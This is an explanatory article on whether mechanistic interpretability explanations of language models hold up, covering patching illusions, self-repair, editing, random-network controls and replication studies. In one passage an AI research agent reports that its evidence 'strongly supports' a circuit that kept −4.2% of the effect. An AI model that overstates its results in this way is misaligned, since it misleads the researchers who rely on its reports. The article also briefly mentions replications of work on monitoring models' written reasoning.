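The two teams' measurements agree more closely than their interpretations do. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the vector leaving layer 8 changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the feed-forward step. A large drop after removing the disconnected part is best treated as a reason to test further. Researchers can also patch the whole component and search in the residual vector, which every update at that position must pass through. They should also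 test the direction on examples the search did not use.

### Parts that compensate for a missing one

A patching illusion makes an unimportant part look important. Ablation can do the reverse, because other parts of the model may compensate for the one removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for the removal of a single attention head.

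They first measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later layers. They then ablated the head and calculated

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{change in logit} - \text{change in direct effect}.$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, so the rest of the model has made up for more than half of the head's missing contribution.

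Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text, and found self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing head. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from normalisation rather than a backup part. A model normalises its final vector before producing logits. Removing a head tends to shorten that vector, so normalisation makes the remaining values larger. If they grow by 2%, a logit of 10 gains 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

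When three name movers are removed from the GPT-2 circuit, two later heads account for 39% of the self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023). These heads normally suppress names that other heads promote, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

If ablating a part leaves the model's answer unchanged, the model can produce the same answer without that part, but the part may still have contributed to the original answer. To check whether it did, researchers can compare the ablation with the part's direct effect, hold later parts at their original values during the ablation, or also ablate any parts suspected of compensating for it.

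### Repairs that work in the wrong place

A successful repair can also mislead. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that replaces one fact in a model by changing the feed-forward weights in a single layer. They chose the layer by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing adds noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", until the model no longer answers "Seattle". It then restores the original internal values a few layers at a time to find where the answer comes back.

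If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the model at that location should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

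Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, which left little variation to predict, so the weak correlation there is less surprising. It is more telling that edits scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, while tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors usually change. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task that closely matched tracing. Tracing results were related to success on that task, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

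Makelov and colleagues suggest that edits work in the wrong place because changing the weights of a feed-forward step can activate a dormant path, as patching did in their small network. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edits almost completely failed.

These results show that a successful edit does not prove the fact was stored where the edit was made, though causal tracing could still locate facts correctly. Researchers can check an explanation by applying the same repair to parts of the model it does not name. In a test like this, the 2024 repair for the "lost in the middle" problem failed when its distance factors were applied to random attention heads, which supports the explanation behind it.

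### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The analysis included a very large number of statistical tests and did not correct for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which researchers obtained plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. The methods they used include sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and matching a network to a simpler causal model. Such a network has learned nothing, so none of these explanations can describe a learned mechanism.

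The paper's own example uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT model with random weights. Some directions in the model's vectors correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a small classifier trained on the vectors did better than chance. With 200 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about ten correlations should look significant by luck alone, but correcting for the number of tests removes that problem.

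Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a classifier can succeed by learning that "dull" goes with bad reviews. That information was already in the input, so the classifier's success doesn't show whether the network computes the sentiment.

Researchers can check a result by running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and counting only what the trained network adds. For classifiers of this kind, the comparison removed some false discoveries and greatly reduced the measured effects. Researchers can also randomise a single block to test whether the result depends on what that block learned. Controls within a trained model, such as the random coordinates in the study of GPT-2's attention sink, serve a related purpose.

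### Several explanations that fit equally well

Better controls do not help if several explanations predict the same results. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence could distinguish it from its rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes two obstacles to this. Underspecification means that the data are compatible with many explanations, and the remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, and separating them requires more targeted interventions.

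Unstated choices in an analysis can make its answer look like the only possible one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in simple formal proofs, then asked whether an ordinary model and a version with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit. The two models appeared to share many of their ten top-scoring attention heads, but their groups of connections overlapped little.

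Much of the overlap in attention heads between the two models came from how the program broke ties. Suppose the same thirty heads tie for ten places in each model. A program that always takes the lowest-numbered heads will choose the same ten both times, but random choices would share only about three on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. A claim that two models share a circuit therefore needs a stated rule for ties and a comparison with the overlap expected by chance.

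A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B for addition and for remembering which object is in which box. They then searched for one circuit using an equal mixture of both tasks. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
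|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, although neither of the separate circuits could do the other's task. Almost all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only its scores could have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

### Circuits that do not carry over

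The same mixing can happen within what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person or changing active sentences to passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth.

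These figures show that a circuit found on one set of sentences often fails on another set with the same structure. They do not show that most pairs use different mechanisms, because transfer in one direction could mean that one mechanism includes the other. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

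Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a circuit given as a list of head numbers cannot be expected to recur in another training run, even if the same function does. Trott names induction heads as a promising candidate for a claim that generalises across models. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes. The heads form at similar stages of training, work with heads that attend to the previous token, and tend to appear at similar relative depths. Trott suggests that they are common because repeating earlier sequences directly helps predict text. Rai and colleagues' results fit this, since completing a repeated sequence was the only one of their four tasks in which every pair transferred in both directions.

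### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that these errors have a common source. A validation score measures the effect of an intervention, but attributing that effect to one mechanism rather than another requires identification assumptions. Activation patching, for example, supports a circuit only if the circuit includes all the relevant paths, the patch activates no dormant path, and the chosen score measures the behaviour in question. Self-repair, the patching illusion and the dependence on ablation each give a reason to doubt one of these assumptions.

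Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to see whether they stated such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, though six discussed them in part. Five papers used a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three partly did so. Only two, both critiques of methods, distinguished them clearly. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts illustrate the problem but don't estimate how common it is in the field.

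In a follow-up, two coders coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They could hardly have found a section in the main text, so zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the first audit. The coders also agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases.

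The case for disclosure does not depend on those counts. Lin and Liu borrow it from econometrics, where authors routinely state the conditions under which a causal estimate holds. They ask authors to:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for accepting them.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a result that would count against it.
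5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply this to the GPT-2 circuit and cite the patching illusion as the kind of failure that researchers would have anticipated with disclosure. The example is a little unfair to Wang's team, because Makelov and colleagues relied on that circuit to tell genuine directions from illusory ones. Lin and Liu also acknowledge the objection that authors might fill disclosure sections with standard phrases. Even if an assumption is false, stating it lets other researchers see which experiment to run next.

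### What interventions can still establish

A controlled intervention can rule out an explanation even when it cannot prove one. For example, blanking out the first word ruled out that word's identity as the cause of GPT-2's attention sink. Showing that a part contributes nothing is harder than showing that the model can do without it, because self-repair can hide the part's contribution.

Positive claims can also become convincing when several kinds of evidence agree. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the vector leaving layer 8 kept its effect after they removed the disconnected part. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive was about 0.78, compared with roughly 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads that signal the repeated name also wrote to the direction they had found. A dormant path could explain a successful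 patch, but not the other two findings.

An incomplete explanation may also be good enough for its purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating explanations as simplified models, judged by how well they answer a stated set of questions. A circuit tested with averages may predict which name GPT-2 will choose but not when GPT-2 will produce a name at all. ROME can change a fact even if the fact is stored outside the weights it edits. A developer who only needs an edit to work can test the edit directly. Predicting whether a failure will return under new conditions requires knowing which mechanism caused it.

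## Attempts to count how many claims hold

No one appears to have measured how often mechanistic explanations of language model failures survive later testing. Doing so would require a list of published explanations, an independent test of each one, and a rule for deciding from the results whether it survived. The closest studies measure other things, such as whether a project's code runs or how strong the published evidence for a claim looks.

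### Rerunning thirty projects

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues checked 30 research projects on the internal workings of neural networks. AI agents produced 20 of them. Ten of these tried to repeat known findings, such as the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, and ten explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm. Human researchers produced the remaining ten projects, which included ROME, the method for editing facts.

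Another AI agent read each project, ran its code and worked through a checklist of up to 23 yes-or-no items. It did this three times, and a project failed an item overall if it failed that item in any run.

| What the agent checked | Projects with at least one failed item | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence: do the results support the claims? | 80.0% | No error bars or significance tests (80.0%) |
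| Reproducibility: does the code run, and does a rerun agree? | 93.3% | Code that stopped with an error (73.3%) |
| Generalisability: does the finding carry over? | 10.0% | No success on a new model (10.0%) |

Many of the failures behind the first two figures are weak evidence about whether a claim is true, so the figures are less alarming than they look. All 20 AI projects and four of the ten human projects lacked measures of statistical uncertainty. A project could also fail on reproducibility because it contained repeated code, or because of an early error that the AI researcher fixed a few lines later.

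The item closest to measuring survival was whether a rerun led to the same conclusion, and only one project in 30 failed it. However, the rerun followed the original plan and code, so a badly designed experiment would usually produce the same wrong conclusion again. The numbers were less stable than the conclusions, and in 36.7% of projects at least one rerun did not match the original results closely enough. In one of these, an AI researcher had reported a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples, while the full data gave 0.72.

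The low failure rate for generalisability is also misleading. The evaluating agent could try up to three times to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one successful example was enough to pass. All three projects that failed were among the ten human projects.

In one of the more serious failures, an AI system acting as a researcher wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the indirect object circuit, although the circuit it found kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name. This is evidence against the AI's report, not the original circuit, so including it in a tally of failed claims would be a mistake.

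### Thirteen graded claims

*Case Studies*, part of a website called Mechanistic Validity, grades 13 published claims by the strength of their evidence. The website's classification scheme dates from May 2026. *Case Studies* lists no author, so readers can't tell whether the graders had a stake in any of the claims.

| Grade | Claims |
|---|---|
| Validated within scope | How a small transformer does modular addition; how a network stores more features than it has dimensions |
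| Triangulated (several kinds of evidence agree) | Induction heads |
| Causally suggestive | Indirect object identification; comparing years; continuing ordered sequences; copy suppression; completing Python documentation; facts stored in feed-forward layers; a board representation in a model that plays Othello |
| Proposed | Sparse autoencoder features as units of computation; classifiers as proof of what a model represents; gender bias in removable parts |

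The graders ask whether a claim's concepts are well defined, whether its causal evidence is sound, whether it generalises, whether its measurements are reliable, and whether its wording goes beyond the evidence. According to Mechanistic Validity, a claim is only as strong as its weakest dimension. The indirect object circuit, for example, has good evidence of necessity and sufficiency, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* finds weaker evidence that the circuit's parts are specific to the task and that nothing else explains the results.

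The top grade depends heavily on the words "within scope". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of modular addition calls the explanation complete for one toy model, but identifies other architectures as the explanation's weak point. Without the restriction to toy models, the weakest-dimension rule would presumably lower the grade.

Three of the 13 claims, or 23%, rank above "causally suggestive", but that isn't a survival rate. The graders assessed existing evidence and ran no new experiments, so a low grade can mean nobody has done the right test. They also chose well-known claims. Only the claim about gender bias concerns a failure, while most of the other 12 explain how models succeed at something.

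### Two explanations of the same small networks

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. It is a simple case of group composition, in which a rule combines any two members of a set into a third. Another case uses the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Small networks can learn to compute the result, but researchers disagreed about how.

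In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the network represents each rearrangement $x$ as a matrix $\rho(x)$ and multiplies the matrices for $x$ and $y$. It then gives every possible answer $z$ the score

$$\text{score}(z) = \operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For one kind of matrix that the networks learn, the trace equals the number of objects left in place minus one. If $z$ is right, undoing it returns all five objects to their places and the score is 4. If $z$ is wrong by a single swap, only three objects return and the score is 2.

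Stander and colleagues studied the same task in 2024 and reached a different conclusion, that each hidden unit responds the same way to whole families of rearrangements. A typical unit is inactive if the combined rearrangement sends, say, the second object to the fourth place. Otherwise it gives higher scores to the answers that do not send it there. With enough such units, the right answer gets the highest score.

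In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in the networks they examined. Each earlier explanation was right about individual units but incomplete about how the units work together. Chughtai's team had not explained how the network multiplies matrices. The explanation from Stander's team was consistent with many choices of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

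In the combined explanation, the matrices shuffle a small fixed set of vectors, and the network needs at least one hidden unit for each pair of vectors. This also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another. The more common kind shuffles five vectors and needs 25 units, while the rarer kind shuffles at least ten and needs 100.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a program could use each explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy without trying every input, which should be possible if the explanation is correct. They trained 100 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. The explanation by Stander's team gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, but it guaranteed nothing for about half of the 100.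 Inspection showed that many of the networks without a guarantee did not fit the new explanation.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to a measured rate, but it counts networks trained on one task, not published claims. A guarantee of 0% is also weak evidence against an explanation, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

Causal tests had not settled the dispute, because Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the Stander team's interventions on a network that the 2024 explanation could not fit. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks learn the task when training includes every possible pair.

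### Replications on other models

In 2024 Anthropic reported that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and that strengthening or weakening these features steered the model's answers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tried to reproduce these results on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers.

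The basic result held. A feature labelled as representing mentions of coffee responded to texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unaltered model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and strengthening the feature changed the answer to coffee.

Other features did not match their labels. One labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin", and weakening it made the model write "casket" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature labelled as mentions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Slightly strengthening a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at twice that strength.

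The study refines Anthropic's claim by showing that extraction and steering work for some features but not reliably for all. Ronge and colleagues chose examples to show what can go wrong rather than sampling features at random, so the study gives no failure rate. Some failures may also come from the labels, which another language model wrote, rather than from the features.

A failed replication on a different model is harder to classify. Jack Lindsey reported that Claude models can sometimes notice a concept that researchers insert into the models' internal vectors. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on Meta's model. This refutes the claim that any large, fully trained chat model has the ability. The narrower claim that Claude has it could still be true, perhaps because of how Anthropic trains its models.

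Lan and colleagues describe Second Look Research as an effort to produce open replications of AI safety research. The group ran a fellowship for this in summer 2026. It found that Google's results on monitoring a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a much more capable model than those Google had tested. That finding is about what a model writes, not which internal part causes a failure. The group also chose influential papers, so even a full count of its results would not show how often claims hold across the field.

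### AI systems that already know the answer

AI systems could let researchers replicate many more studies and so test more claims. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had their AI research system reproduce 16 papers, and human experts and Claude Opus 5 scored how reliably it ran the experiments. The scores rate the system rather than the published claims, so a low score could mean that the AI made a mistake or that the published result was wrong.

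A good score can mislead too, because the AI being tested may remember the published explanation. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each part does. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But when they asked Claude about the GPT-2 indirect object circuit without giving it any experimental data, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

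Claude's accuracy fell substantially when Haklay and colleagues scrambled more than about 70% of the experimental data, so it must have used the data to some extent, not just memory. With less scrambling, accuracy barely changed, which could mean either that the answer came from memory or that the pattern was still detectable despite the noise.

When an AI disagrees with a published explanation, the explanation may be wrong. For example, one attention head in Pythia-160M had been labeled in published work as attending to the previous token, but over 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A count that treats published explanations as correct would mark an AI wrong for doubting that label.

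### Why the rate depends on the counting

Suppose researchers have published 40 explanations and others have tested ten of them. Three were confirmed, four refined, one contested and two refuted. The survival rate could then be any of these:

| What counts as surviving | Among the 10 tested | Among all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | 30% | 7.5% |
| Confirmed or refined | 70% | 17.5% |

The right-hand column counts the 30 untested explanations as failures. If all 30 held, the rate for "confirmed or refined" would be 92.5%. Unless the ten tested explanations are typical of the rest, the rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 92.5%.

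The claims checked so far probably aren't typical, because researchers return to famous ones. The GPT-2 indirect object circuit appears in the projects Bai and colleagues checked, in the graded claims, in the work of Haklay and colleagues, and in most of the studies of misleading causal tests. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the share of claims found to hold. Famous claims may have better evidence than obscure ones, but critics may also pick claims they already doubt.

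Unpublished results also bias the count. If three more teams had each tested another explanation from the list, found that it failed and not reported it, the true figure among tested explanations would be 7 out of 13, or 54%, instead of 70%. A count based only on journals and conferences would also miss the failed introspection replication, which appeared as a forum post.

Almost any failed claim can also count as "refined" if its supporters may narrow it afterwards to the one model where it worked. Whether a claim survives depends too on how detailed it is. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that models of different sizes tend to use the same algorithm for a task, while the size of the circuit changes. A claim about the algorithm would survive that comparison even though a claim about the exact list of parts would fail.

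Some explanations can no longer be tested on the original models. Anthropic has retired Claude-1.3, one of the models in the first lost-in-the-middle study, and outside researchers never had access to the internal values of Claude 3 Sonnet. A test on a substitute model can't settle the original claim, because a failure could mean either that the claim was wrong or that the substitute works differently.

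### Proposals for continuous review

Lan and colleagues argue that the group composition dispute shows the limits of peer review, since both conflicting papers had passed it. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. Experts would turn the lessons from these posts into guidelines. A separate system would record which experiments and earlier claims each conclusion depends on, so that if a later test overturned one result, readers could see which others were in doubt.

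Such a platform would make unpublished failures easier to find, but only if researchers used it, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn against treating the guidelines as proof that a claim is correct. Volunteers would probably still choose to test the best-known claims.

Estimating a survival rate would require a more deliberate design. Researchers could list every explanation of a model failure published in a given period and draw a random sample. Before running any tests, they would write down the exact version of each claim to test, the models to use, and the results that would count as confirmed, refined, contested or refuted. They would publish every result and report the untestable explanations separately.

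The checking alone would be manageable. Bai and colleagues' human reviewers needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human-written project, so at that rate 100 projects would take about 335 hours. Most of the work would be designing and running new experiments, because rerunning the old code can't show whether the explanation was right.
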